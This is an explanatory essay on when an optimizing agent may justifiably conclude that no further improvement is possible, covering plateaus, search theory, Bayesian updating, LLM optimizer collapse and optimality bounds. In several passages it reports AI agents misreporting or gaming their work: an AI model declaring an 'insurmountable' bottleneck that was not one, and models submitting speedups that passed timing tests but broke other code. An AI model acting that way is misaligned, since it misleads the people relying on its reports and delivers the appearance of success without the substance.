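# When an optimizing agent is justified in concluding that no further improvement is possible

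## What the claim "no further improvement is possible" can mean

Optimization is the search for a solution that makes some measured quantity as large or as small as possible. The agent searching may be an engineer, a numerical algorithm, or an AI system that edits and runs code. Except on small problems, no agent can try every solution, so at some point it has to stop and return the best one it has found. People often explain stopping by saying that no further improvement is possible. That claim can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

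### A program that takes 12.4 seconds

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to speed up a program that matches customer records. The program takes 20 seconds on a fixed test file. The running time on that file is the objective, the quantity the agent tries to minimize. (The same reasoning applies to objectives that should be maximized, such as profit or accuracy.) The company requires that the output stay the same, the code stay in Python, and the program run on the same machine. Every version of the program that meets these conditions is an allowed solution.

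The agent's search procedure is to change one function or setting, run the test, and keep the change if the time drops. Its budget, the total effort it may spend, is 200 such trials. After 90 trials the time is down to 12.4 seconds, and that version is the incumbent, the best solution found so far. The term is standard among people who build solvers, programs that solve optimization problems stated in mathematical form. Gurobi's *MIP Logging*, a guide to the output of one commercial solver, uses it in the same sense. The incumbent does not improve in trials 91 to 150. Such a stretch is called a plateau.

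The agent would like to know its headroom, the difference between the incumbent's value and the best attainable value. If the incumbent takes 12.4 seconds and the fastest allowed version takes 9, the headroom is 3.4 seconds, but the agent cannot get that number from its log. Researchers usually have to substitute something observable for the unknown best value. For example, *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a run's best score lies below what other runs reach on the same task, which understates the headroom if all the runs missed the same improvement.

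The incumbent 12.4-second version works through a sorted list, while the 9-second version uses a hash table, which finds a record directly from its key. Switching to the hash table means rewriting five functions together. Any one of these edits alone breaks the program or slows it down. The incumbent is therefore a local optimum, meaning that no small change improves it, though a distant solution is better. The 9-second version is the global optimum, the best of all the allowed solutions. Which changes count as small depends on the procedure. For an agent that rewrites five functions in one trial, the hash table is a single step away, so the incumbent is not a local optimum.

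### Four claims

At trial 150 the agent reports that no further improvement is possible. It could mean any of these:

1. Nothing better exists among the allowed solutions.
2. This procedure will not find anything better within this budget.
3. Further search would cost more than it is likely to gain.
4. The agent has stopped finding improvements.

In the example so far, the agent has stopped finding improvements, which anyone can check in the log. "Nothing better exists" is false, because a program that is 3.4 seconds faster exists. "This procedure will not find anything better" is true if the hash table is the only remaining improvement, because single edits cannot produce it. Whether further search is worthwhile is still open, since we don't yet know what resources a trial uses or how often the company runs the program. If nothing better exists, no procedure will find it, but this is the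 only case where one of these claims strictly follows from another.

People who build solvers already distinguish most of these meanings. JuMP's *Models*, the reference page for an interface that passes problems to solvers, requires a solver that halts to return a code for the reason. One code means that it found a globally optimal solution. Another means that it reached a local optimum, could not find a direction for improvement, or otherwise finished "without global guarantees". There are separate codes for running out of time and for being unable to make further progress. No code means that a better solution is not worth looking for. The user makes that judgement beforehand, by choosing a time limit or a tolerance. The codes don't separate the meanings completely, because a solver that stops within the user's tolerance of a proven bound may return the code for an optimal solution.

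### Where the claims come apart

An agent can stop finding improvements while better solutions exist, as the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 did on a hiring test at Anthropic, the company that makes it. The test asks for a program that finishes in as few clock cycles as possible on a simulated chip. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Hume, who designed the test, describes watching the model reach the company's passing score in under an hour and then stop, "convinced it had hit an insurmountable memory bandwidth bottleneck". People who take the test usually come to believe the same thing. After Hume told the model what cycle count was attainable, it thought for a while and found a trick that works around the bottleneck.

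The rules and the model were the same as before, and the only new thing was the information that further improvement was possible, and how much. The model's argument about memory evidently ruled out only programs of the kind it had been writing, and the trick was a different kind of program. Further improvements followed. Hume lists 1790 cycles for Claude Opus 4.5 in a casual session, 1487 after 11.5 hours in a setup that gave it more computation, and 1363 after many hours in an improved version of that setup. Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*, the guide to a public leaderboard for the same test, lists 999 for a four-hour run of a later model, Claude Fable 5.

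A plateau can mislead many competitors at once, too. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers try to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance on eight graphics processors (GPUs) in the least time. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that they had cut the time from 45 minutes to 3 by January 2025, and that it stayed near 3 minutes until July. The code already contained many optimizations, so a competitor might reasonably have called it finished. Over the next three months the record fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds. In May 2026, students cut the record by 0.6 seconds to 81.2 seconds after dozens of failed experiments, according to *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026).

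Conversely, sometimes nothing better exists but the search shows no sign of this. If 12.4 seconds had been the true minimum in the company's case, the log at trial 90 would still have shown recent progress. Gurobi's *What is the MIPGap* explains that a solver sometimes finds the global optimum early, while its optimality gap (the distance from the incumbent to a proven bound) is still as large as 40%. The solver spends the rest of the run proving that nothing better exists, and until it finishes, that claim is true but unproven.

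The difference between what exists and what a given procedure can find is the subject of a simple model by two researchers at METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, treat improvements as apples on a tree. A human picks slowly but can reach every apple. A robot picks fast, up to a certain height. If only the robot works, the share of apples left after an effort of $x$ is

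$$\lambda e^{-rx} + (1-\lambda),$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of apples within the robot's reach and $r$ is the rate at which it finds them. The first term shrinks towards zero and the second never moves. Take $\lambda = 0.6$ and $r = 0.05$ per trial, numbers chosen only for illustration. After 100 trials the apples still within reach make up 0.4% of the original crop, and another 40% hang above it. One more trial will find almost nothing on a tree that is two-fifths full.

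A robot that could reach 99% of the apples would leave a log with the same flat end. The flat end is therefore decent evidence that this robot has picked all it can reach, but poor evidence of how many apples remain on the tree. The model simplifies real searches by drawing a sharp line at the robot's height and ignoring the ability to direct attention to promising places. When a procedure makes random edits, "will not find it" is usually a matter of probability and depends heavily on the number of trials. An improvement that 50 more trials would almost surely miss might turn up in 50,000.

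The claim that an improvement is "not worth looking for" depends on the price of a trial and the value of a gain, which the other claims leave out. For two weeks in 2026, the company Prime Intellect let two AI agents work on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of minutes. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that the agents used about 10,000 runs and 14,000 GPU-hours and improved the best result from the human baseline of 2990 steps to 2930, a gain of 2%. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, this would have cost $28,000, which is a lot for a hobbyist but perhaps very little for a laboratory that can use the same trick in a large training run. Prime Intellect ran the agents on idle machines, so its own cost was lower.

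A small percentage improvement can be very valuable when it applies to something large. Cunningham and Shetty cite AlphaEvolve, a Google coding agent that found a better scheduling rule, which recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing power. Cutting the record-matching program's running time by 0.7% would save less than a tenth of a second.

Whether search is worth its cost also depends on what the agent knows at the time. Suppose again that 12.4 seconds is the true minimum, but the agent has good reason to believe there is a one-in-five chance that its remaining 50 trials, which cost $10 in total, will find a saving worth $1,000. The expected gain is $200, so the agent should continue, even though it will find nothing. Further search is worth its cost until the agent learns more, although no better result exists at any point.

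### Changing what is allowed

"Nothing better exists" always refers to a particular set of allowed solutions. Suppose the agent finds the hash table and someone proves that no Python version on that machine can beat 9 seconds. Then the company permits a rewrite in C, which usually runs much faster, and the time drops to 1 second. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't show whether the program can be improved now that C is allowed. Allowing a new algorithm has the same effect if the rules had required the old one.

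Which claim a new tool reopens depends on the tool. A compiler that turns the same source code into faster machine code adds solutions that were not available before, so it can reopen "nothing better exists". A profiler, which shows where a program spends its time, makes existing solutions easier to find but adds none, so it reopens only "this procedure will not find it".

The set of allowed solutions is often vaguer than people think. When Hume built a replacement test around a difficult rearrangement of data on a chip, Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote the whole computation so that the rearrangement was unnecessary. The test allowed this, but it would not have worked in the real problem behind the test, so Hume changed the test to exclude it. In *SWE-fficiency* (2025), a benchmark in which language models speed up real software, some of the models' edits passed the timing test but broke other code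 that relied on the same functions. If such edits count, more speedup is possible than an engineer could achieve while keeping that code working. The speedrun version that Prime Intellect entered avoids this problem with written limits. Competitors may change only the optimizer (the rule that updates the model during training), the schedules, the initialization and some settings, so a record under those rules doesn't show how much a new model design could gain.

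### Two ways to get the decision wrong

Premature surrender means stopping while the expected gain from further search is still worth the resources it would use. Overpersistence means continuing after it no longer is. Because both definitions weigh expected gain against resources, an agent that stops while improvement is still possible has not necessarily made a mistake, nor has one that continues after its last 50 trials produced no improvement.

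AI agents show signs of both premature surrender and needless persistence. *SWE-fficiency* found that models tend to stop once they have a measurable speedup, well short of what an expert achieves, which looks premature wherever another attempt would take little time or compute. In the experiments of *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents could consult an information source that kept failing. When the budget was doubled, agents that could see it answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. They made roughly twice as many calls to the failing source and succeeded no more often.

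The harm from each error varies enormously. If the company runs its program a million times a day, stopping at 12.4 seconds instead of 9 wastes about 944 hours of machine time every day. If it runs the program once a week, stopping there wastes just under three minutes a year, which may not justify spending even a few dollars on further search. Trials vary too. A trial on a spare test machine costs almost nothing, but a bad version on the live system could lose customers, and overpersistence may then be by far the more harmful error.

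The two errors also differ in how easy they are to notice. Overpersistence shows up as spending, which a budget limits. Premature surrender goes unnoticed because nobody sees the version that the agent never found, and the loss continues for as long as the program is in use. The harm is greater if the agent says "impossible" when it means "I have stopped finding improvements", because the company may then buy a faster machine or tell the next engineer not to try.

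### What could support each claim

To support "nothing better exists", an agent needs a proof, a bound, or a complete check of the allowed solutions. The values it has seen are not enough. Törn points out in *Global Optimization* that, without additional information or assumptions about the problem, there is no way to judge the quality of a solution after a given number of steps. Statistics of past trials can support "this procedure will not find it" if the agent knows something about how the procedure samples. To support "not worth looking for", the agent needs probabilities of further gains and a value for the resources each trial uses. Together these determine a reservation value, the incumbent value at which the expected gain from one more trial equals the value of the resources it uses. A plateau alone shows only that the improvements have stopped coming. *Knowing When to Stop Thinking*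 (2026) proposes a rule that ends a search after a set number of rounds with too little progress, and states that the rule detects insufficient recent improvement but does not prove that the search has converged.

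## What an unsuccessful search shows

The agent speeding up the record-matching program has gone 60 trials without an improvement, although a version that is 3.4 seconds faster exists. The running times it has measured are consistent with any amount of further improvement, so how much it should infer from those failures depends on what else it knows.

### Why measured values cannot rule out a better solution

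Take an agent that minimizes an unknown function $f$ on the numbers between 0 and 1. It can pick a number and see the function's value there, and it knows nothing else. It can never establish that nothing better exists, for the following reason:

1. After $N$ trials there is still an interval between two neighbouring trial points that the agent has not entered.
2. Let $g$ be a second function that equals $f$ outside this interval and dips below the incumbent's value inside it. The dip can be smooth, so $g$ need not look odd.
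3. Every trial so far would have returned the same value on $g$ as on $f$. If the agent doesn't use randomness, it would have picked the same points on $g$, stopped at the same moment and made the same report.
4. If the report "nothing better exists" is true of $f$, it is false of $g$.

More trials only narrow the interval. *Global optimization requires global information* (Baritompa and Stephens, 1996) extends the argument to searches that run forever. It shows that to find the global optimum value, a deterministic method must sample a dense set, meaning one that comes arbitrarily close to every allowed point.

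Choosing points at random doesn't help. If the range is divided into 20,000 equal intervals and the agent makes 200 random trials, it can visit at most 200 intervals. The chances of visiting each interval therefore add up to at most 200, so at least one interval has a 1% chance or less of being visited. The agent will almost certainly miss a dip that lies within that interval. Baritompa and Stephens prove that for some functions the probability of success is arbitrarily small. Their example is simulated annealing, a popular method that sometimes accepts a worse solution at random to leave a local optimum.

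The argument fails once the agent knows something about the function as a whole. If $f$ can change only slowly, a deep dip does not fit into a narrow gap, so step 2 fails. Törn gives another example of useful knowledge. A search can succeed only if some trial lands in the global minimum's region of attraction, the set of points from which downhill steps lead to that minimum. An agent that knows a lower limit on the region's size can calculate how likely its trials were to hit it. Neumaier, in *My Views on Some Global Optimization Methods*, distinguishes methods with built-in guarantees, which need global information about the problem, from methods that use only function values, which can never guarantee that they have not missed the optimum.

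The record-matching agent is better off than the agent in the argument because it can read the source code. It can notice that the program works through a sorted list, and it may know that a hash table often does the same job faster. The impossibility argument doesn't cover this kind of knowledge, and an agent that looks only at its log of running times doesn't use it.

### What "no free lunch" implies

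In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), Wolpert and Macready showed that all search methods that never repeat a trial perform equally well when averaged over every function that assigns values to solutions. The result assumes that the sets of solutions and possible values are finite and that each function has equal weight.

When every function is equally likely, the value of an untried solution is independent of all the values seen so far. Suppose scores are whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, higher is better, the incumbent scores 990, and 1,000 solutions are still untried. Each has a 1% chance of beating the incumbent, whether the last 60 trials brought ten improvements or none. The chance that at least one is better is $1 - 0.99^{1000}$, or about 99.996%. A plateau is therefore evidence against further improvement only because it rules out the few solutions tried.

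Some search methods do work better than others in practice, although people sometimes cite the theorem to argue otherwise. The theorem averages over all possible functions, and in almost all of them similar solutions have unrelated values. Real objectives are very different. Changing one line of a real program, for example, usually leaves its running time close to what it was. Where similar solutions tend to have similar values, past trials carry information about untried ones, and some methods use it better than others. The theorem does imply that this information comes from an assumption about the problem, so an agent that infers anything from a plateau is relying on such an assumption, knowingly or not.

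### Shortest programs and fastest programs

There is no general method for determining by reasoning whether a computer program can be improved further, even when the agent has a complete description of the problem.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. An agent can show that a short program prints the string by running it, but showing that no shorter one exists is much harder. The agent could try all the shorter programs, but some of them never halt, and no algorithm can identify these in every case. Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that formal proof doesn't solve the problem. Given any proof system that proves only true statements, one can write a program that goes through its proofs one by one until it finds a proof that some particular string has no program shorter than 1,000,000 bits, and then prints that string. This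 program might be 10,000 bits long. If it ever found such a proof, a 10,000-bit program would have printed a string that needs at least 1,000,000 bits, which is a contradiction. So the system contains no such proof for any string.

Most long strings are incompressible because there are too few short programs to produce them all. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. An agent asked to compress a million random bits would nearly always be right to report that no substantial improvement is possible, but it could never prove it.

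Manuel Blum's speedup theorem of 1967 shows that some computable functions have no fastest program, and that the gap between a program and a faster one can be as large as one likes. For example, there is a function such that for every program that computes it, another program needs at most the logarithm of the first one's running time on all but finitely many inputs. The second program can be improved on in the same way, and so on without end. An agent searching for a faster program for such a function would always be wrong to conclude that none exists.

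I don't expect either result to matter much to the company with the 12.4-second program. Blum built the functions in the theorem specifically to prove it, and the finitely many exceptions may include every input anyone will ever use. On a fixed file and machine, a program takes a whole number of clock cycles, and that number cannot fall forever, so a fastest version exists. Chaitin's result rules out a general method of certification, but proofs about restricted problems are still possible. If the set of allowed solutions is small enough, the agent can check them all.

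### How much a failed search should change the agent's mind

Short of a proof, a failed search is still evidence, and its strength depends on the detection probability $d$, the chance that the search would have found a better solution if one existed. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that a better solution exists. The search can fail in two ways. Either a better solution exists and the search misses it, which has probability $p(1-d)$, or there is nothing to find, which has probability $1-p$. The chance that a better solution exists after a failure is the first probability divided by the sum of both:

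$$P(\text{better exists} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + 1 - p}.$$

With $d = 1$ the search was exhaustive and the answer is zero. With $d = 0$ the failure changes nothing. For an agent that starts at $p = 0.5$, the cases in between look like this:

| Search that failed | Chance of missing a better solution | Chance that one exists |
|---|---|---|
| One search with $d = 0.9$ | 0.10 | 0.09 |
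| One search with $d = 0.3$ | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Five independent searches with $d = 0.3$ | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Five searches with $d = 0.3$ and one shared blind spot | 0.70 | 0.41 |

In the last row, the agent's method has a 30% chance of being able to find the better solution, and always finds it if it can. If the first search fails, the other four will fail for the same reason, so they add no evidence. Five runs of the same model with the same instructions may be close to this case.

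The starting probability also matters. An agent that was 90% sure that a better solution existed should still put the chance at 47% after a failed search with $d = 0.9$.

A single value of $d$ can also fail to show which kinds of improvement are still likely. Suppose the record-matching agent initially gave a 50% chance to "nothing better exists", 25% to "a single edit would help" and 25% to "only a rewrite of several functions would help". Its 60 failed trials had a 0.95 probability of finding a useful single edit if one existed, but could not have found a rewrite. The chance that something better exists is now 34%, and a rewrite accounts for 95% of that chance. Another 60 single edits would be nearly pointless, but one attempt at a rewrite could be well worth making.

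### The no alternatives argument

Philosophers of science have studied the same inference in another setting. Physicists sometimes trust a theory they cannot yet test, partly because nobody has found a satisfactory alternative. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) ask in *The No Alternatives Argument* whether this failure is evidence that the theory is empirically adequate, meaning it agrees with all past and future observations.

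Their model has an unknown number of alternatives and an unknown difficulty of finding them, which includes the cleverness and resources of the scientists. They assume that difficulty and the number of alternatives are independent, and that failure to find an alternative bears on the theory only through the number of alternatives. They also assume that more alternatives never raise the chance of failure or the chance that scientists have already found an adequate theory, and that greater difficulty never lowers the chance of failure. For at least two possible numbers of alternatives, both the chance of failure and the chance of adequacy must differ. Under these assumptions, failure always raises the probability that the theory is adequate, even if there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as the scientist is not certain that there are.

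For an optimizing agent, the alternatives are the better solutions, and "adequate" means that none exist. The theorem then agrees with the formula above, in which any failed search with $d > 0$ lowers the probability that a better solution exists. But the theorem gives only the direction of the change, and most of the dispute is about its size.

Dawid and colleagues themselves point out that failure also supports the hypothesis that the problem is too hard for the people working on it, and may support that hypothesis more strongly than it supports the theory. For example, suppose an agent thinks its searches are equally likely to be all good ($d = 0.9$) or all poor ($d = 0.1$), starts from $p = 0.5$, and then fails five times. If it treated the searches as independent, with the average $d = 0.5$, it would put the chance of a better solution at 3%, but the correct figure is 23%. The five failures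 also raise the probability that the searches are poor from 50% to 61%.

Vasudev Menon (2019), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the support is significant only if one assumes implausible prior probabilities for the number of alternatives. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the necessary priors are plausible in a successful research field. Whether the support is significant therefore depends mainly on the field's track record. Dawid and colleagues argue that if the field's theories have repeatedly made correct predictions, there were probably few alternatives to choose from, and that this may justify some confidence in a new theory of the same kind.

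The philosopher Kyle Stanford takes a less favourable view of science's record, arguing that past scientists repeatedly failed to think of the theories that later replaced their own. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives, and *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation* (Magnus 2009) defends it as a deep point about science. In terms of the formula, these scientists had a low detection probability and no way to know this. An optimizing agent that has worked on many similar problems has an advantage, because it can check how often its earlier reports of "nothing better" held up.

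Both sides also need to decide what counts as an alternative. Dawid and colleagues treat theories that differ only in a parameter's value as one theory, because inventing a new mechanism is much harder than adjusting a number. The same distinction matters when an agent counts its failed trials.

### Thousands of trials, two or three ideas

Ran, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *An Important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers*, studied searches in which a language model proposes candidates, receives their scores and proposes more. They use "principle" to mean the design idea that a family of candidates shares. A search has collapsed at the level of principles when it keeps producing new candidates but draws them all from the same few principles.

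The researchers used three kinds of task. In the first, the model wrote GPU kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor, with 200 trials per run. In the second, it designed molecules to meet five goals at once, with 5,000 trials. In the third, it chose a few members of a network so that their average state tracked that of the whole network. Most runs used an evolutionary search program called ExLLM with one of several models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5.

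To judge whether a run had collapsed, they checked for:

- **A large gap to a known solution.** For example, the best kernel was at least twice as slow as an expert's, or the best molecule scored below 4.3 when the best known one scores 4.699.
- **Few principles among the best candidates.** They counted principles in a way that gives little weight to rare ones. If 49 of 50 molecules share one core structure and the last has another, the effective number is about 1.1.
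- **A long plateau.** The run made almost no further progress from a point where at least 30% of its budget remained.

Of 161 assessable runs, 55.3% met all three conditions, which the researchers call strong support for collapse. Including runs with limited support raises the share to 78.3%. The lower figure is safer to quote for narrowing, because a run could receive limited support for a large gap and a long plateau without clear evidence that its principles had narrowed. The results also depend on the cut-offs. Among 82 kernel runs, 55 met all three conditions when the plateau had to leave 20% of the budget, and 36 did when it had to leave 50%.

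The molecule runs with Claude Sonnet 5 show that a long plateau doesn't rule out further improvement. On average, they stopped making progress after about 1,170 of 5,000 trials, with a best score of 3.975. More than 3,800 further trials gained at most 0.01, although a molecule that scores 0.72 higher exists. The effective number of core structures among the best 50 molecules had fallen from 39 to 2.6. A standard measure of molecular diversity fell much less, from 0.84 to 0.53, so someone watching only that measure could have thought the search was still fairly broad.

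The kernel runs suggest that agents lose good ideas by giving up on them after a slow first attempt. When the first attempt at a new approach beat the incumbent, the agent typically wrote 59 more kernels using that approach. When the first attempt took more than twice as long as the incumbent, the agent typically wrote only one more, and 36% of such approaches never got a second attempt. The expert's approach appeared 18 times in these runs and started out slower than the incumbent in 16 of them, yet it eventually produced the run's fastest kernel 11 times. Ran and colleagues point out that these are correlations, but they are still a good reason to distrust an agent that says it has already tried an approach and found it slower, since one rough attempt is unlikely to show what the approach can do.

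Narrowing is harmless if the search narrows to the right place. As a control, the researchers used a network small enough to check every possible choice. None of the 25 runs there had a large gap, and average errors were within 5% of the true minimum, though most runs had concentrated on a few members of the network. The researchers could tell that this narrowing was harmless only because they had a reference solution, since an agent can't distinguish harmless from harmful narrowing by looking at its own concentration.

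A common response to a plateau is to add diversity. On the molecule task, Ran and colleagues tried more random sampling, proposals that ignore earlier candidates, web search, and combinations of models. Of 65 such runs, 73.8% showed support for collapse and 53.8% showed strong support, compared with 95% and 80% of ExLLM's 20 ordinary runs with the four main models. Scores rose only slightly, from an average of 4.03 in the ordinary runs to averages between 4.05 and 4.29 with added diversity, and only four of the 65 runs exceeded 4.6. All the variants added diversity from the start, so the experiment tested whether diversity prevents collapse, not whether it can help a search that is already stuck.

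Some models did much better when they were told, after 40% of the budget, which principle lies behind the best known molecules. DeepSeek V4 Flash's average score rose from 4.00 to 4.699, equal to the best known score, but GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 did not improve. On kernels, naming the expert's approach at the start made the results 17% slower on average, while a general warning against settling too early made them 17% faster. A model may be unable to carry out a good idea even when told about it, so its failure is weak evidence against the idea.

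### Records that stood for decades

When a record has stood for decades, many people have presumably tried to beat it. Their failure is evidence that the record is near the limit, but by Bayes' rule, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely at least one of them was to succeed if a much better result were possible. Even with many attempts, that chance may be low because they may have shared a blind spot.

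Matrix multiplication is a good test case. A matrix is a table of numbers, and the school method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication* explains that one can keep subdividing larger matrices in this way, so the savings grow with size.

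The record of 49 multiplications for 4x4 matrices stood for 56 years. In 2025 Google's AlphaEvolve found a method with 48 that uses complex numbers. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, soon converted it to one that needs only rational numbers. For matrices with 4,096 rows, where the method applies six times over, saving one multiplication in 49 each time removes about 12% of the total.

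The record is still 48 multiplications. The University of Lille's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm* lists variants from 2026 that reduce total arithmetic but still use 48 multiplications. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists 47 as an unsolved problem and adds that few people believe 48 is the minimum.

Even the old record depended on which methods and arithmetic were allowed. MaplePrimes' *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* points out that a method published by Shmuel Winograd in 1968 used 48 multiplications. It relies on the order of multiplication not mattering, which is true of numbers but not of the blocks of a larger matrix, so nobody can apply it repeatedly to larger matrices as they can Strassen's method. A few years before AlphaEvolve, another Google system, AlphaTensor, had reached 47 for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0.

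Strassen's other record, 7 multiplications for 2×2 matrices, cannot be improved, because Winograd proved in 1971 that 6 are not enough. In 2024 both records were 55 years old, so their age could not show that only one of them was optimal.

Expecting improvement to continue may be a mistake too. For very large $n$, Strassen's method multiplies two $n \times n$ matrices in about $n^{2.81}$ steps. By 2022 the best exponent was about 2.373, and many researchers expected it to fall eventually to 2. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes a proof from autumn 2026 that 9/4, or 2.25, is attainable, and Shpilka (2026) gives an explicit algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in a preprint that the exponent is exactly 9/4, which would rule out any lower one. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent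 of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that the preprint comes with a partial machine-checked proof. If the full proof holds, anyone who expects a lower exponent because of fifty years of progress is mistaken.

The unit distance conjecture stood longer than the record of 49. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives a number that grows only slightly faster than $n$, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported that month. Eighty years of failure to improve on the grid had been only weak evidence that no better arrangement existed.

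These cases show that old records can fall, but not how often they do, because I chose cases where the record had fallen or the limit was known.

Problems that nobody has managed to solve rarely make the news, and a catalogue of solved problems leaves them out. To estimate a base rate, someone would have to list every record of a certain age on a certain date and count how many were beaten in the following years. Even that figure would apply only to the kinds of search people were using at the time. AlphaEvolve did not repeat the searches of the previous 56 years, so their failures were weak evidence about its chances.

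## Bounds on how good any solution can be

A bound is a value that no solution can beat under stated assumptions. For example, Winograd proved that multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes at least 7 multiplications by any method, including methods nobody has thought of. If the value of the best solution found so far equals a bound, no better solution exists, and no other kind of evidence can establish this. Checking every allowed solution also proves a bound, though often very slowly.

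### A small proof of optimality

A factory makes $x$ tonnes of one product and $y$ tonnes of another. It earns 3 per tonne on the first and 2 per tonne on the second, and its labour, machines and customers limit what it can make:

$$\text{maximize } 3x+2y \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+y\le 4,\quad x+3y\le 6,\quad x\le 3,\quad x,y\ge 0.$$

This is a linear program, a problem whose objective and constraints are all weighted sums of the unknowns. The plan $x=3$, $y=1$ meets every constraint and earns 11. To see that no plan earns more, double the first constraint, which gives $2x+2y\le 8$, and add the third, $x\le 3$. The sum is

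$$3x+2y\le 11.$$

The left side is the factory's profit. Every allowed plan satisfies the constraints, so none can earn more than 11. The multipliers 2 and 1 are a certificate of this bound. Anyone can check them in a few seconds without knowing how the factory found its plan or how many others it tried.

The factory can find good multipliers systematically. Multiply the three constraints by non-negative numbers $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ and add them up:

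$$(u_1+u_2+u_3)\,x+(u_1+3u_2)\,y\;\le\;4u_1+6u_2+3u_3.$$

If the coefficient of $x$ is at least 3 and that of $y$ is at least 2, the left side is at least the profit, so the right side is a bound on the profit. Finding the smallest such bound is a second linear program, called the dual of the first. Any multipliers that meet its conditions give a valid bound, even if it isn't the smallest. For example, tripling the first constraint and ignoring the others shows that the profit is at most 12. By the strong duality theorem, if a linear program has an optimal solution, the smallest bound from the dual equals the optimal value. Every solvable linear program therefore has a short certificate of optimality, unlike Chaitin's long strings.

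Before the search is finished, an optimality gap usually remains between the incumbent and the bound. Suppose the factory's best plan so far is $x=2$, $y=1$, which earns 8, and its best bound is 12. The gap is 4, but the headroom is only 3. A better plan or a better bound would narrow the gap, but the agent can't tell from the gap's size how much of it is due to the plan and how much to the bound.

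### Why a local optimum can be enough

The argument that measured values can't rule out a better solution relied on a dip hidden between two trial points. In a convex problem, no deep dip can hide there. A minimization problem is convex if the straight line between any two allowed solutions contains only allowed solutions, and if the function never rises above the straight line between two points on its graph. In symbols, for allowed solutions $a$ and $b$ and any $t$ between 0 and 1,

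$$f\big((1-t)a+tb\big)\le(1-t)f(a)+tf(b).$$

In such a problem every local optimum is global:

1. Suppose $a$ is a local optimum, but some distant solution $b$ has a lower value.
2. Move from $a$ a small fraction $t$ of the way towards $b$. The new point is allowed, and its value is at most $(1-t)f(a)+tf(b)$, which is less than $f(a)$.
3. This holds however small $t$ is, so a tiny change improves $a$. Then $a$ was not a local optimum after all.

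An agent minimizing a convex function can get a bound from a single trial, because the function never falls below any of its tangent lines. Suppose the allowed numbers run from 0 to 10, and at the incumbent $x=4$ the value is 20 and the slope is 0.5. The tangent line is lowest at $x=0$, where it equals $20-0.5\times 4=18$. The value therefore can't be lower than 18 anywhere in the range, so the headroom is at most 2.

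Linear programs are convex, so a solver has found the optimum when no small change improves its solution. The agent must establish that its problem is convex from the problem's description, since a finite number of measured values can't prove it. Convexity doesn't apply to the record-matching program, because there is no program halfway between one that works through a sorted list and one that uses a hash table.

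### Branch and bound

Many practical problems are not convex because some choices must be whole numbers. Suppose the factory can make only whole tonnes, and a shortage of labour changes the first constraint to $x+y\le 3.5$. The same multipliers as before show that the profit is at most $2\times 3.5+3=10$. The plan $x=3$, $y=0.5$ reaches this bound, but it includes half a tonne. The best whole-number plan the factory has found is $x=3$, $y=0$, which earns 9.

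The bound of 10 comes from a relaxation, a version of the problem with one of the rules dropped. Every plan that was allowed before is still allowed, so no whole-number plan can beat the relaxation's optimum. To close the remaining gap of 1, the factory can split the problem in two:

- **If $y=0$,** the profit is $3x$, which is at most 9.
- **If $y\ge 1$,** the profit is $3(x+y)-y$, which is at most $10.5-1=9.5$. Whole tonnes earn a whole number, so it is at most 9.

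No plan in either branch beats 9, so the incumbent is optimal.

Solvers apply this method, called branch and bound, on a much larger scale. They split a problem into subproblems, solve a relaxation of each, and discard a subproblem as soon as its bound is no better than the incumbent. One discarded subproblem can contain billions of solutions that the solver never evaluated. The number of subproblems can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, so the solver may not finish in a reasonable time. If the user interrupts it, though, the most optimistic bound among the open subproblems is a valid bound for the whole problem, so the user knows how far from optimal the incumbent could be.

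### A walk to 81,998 bars

The travelling-salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a given set of places. *Solution of a Large-Scale Traveling-Salesman Problem* (Dantzig, Fulkerson and Johnson, 1954) proved that a certain tour of 49 American cities is the shortest. In 2025 four researchers did the same for a walk to 81,998 bars in South Korea. The walk takes 15,386,177 seconds, or about 178 days, and no other order of stops would save even one second, according to the University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*. The number of possible tours is roughly a 2 followed by 367,308 zeros.

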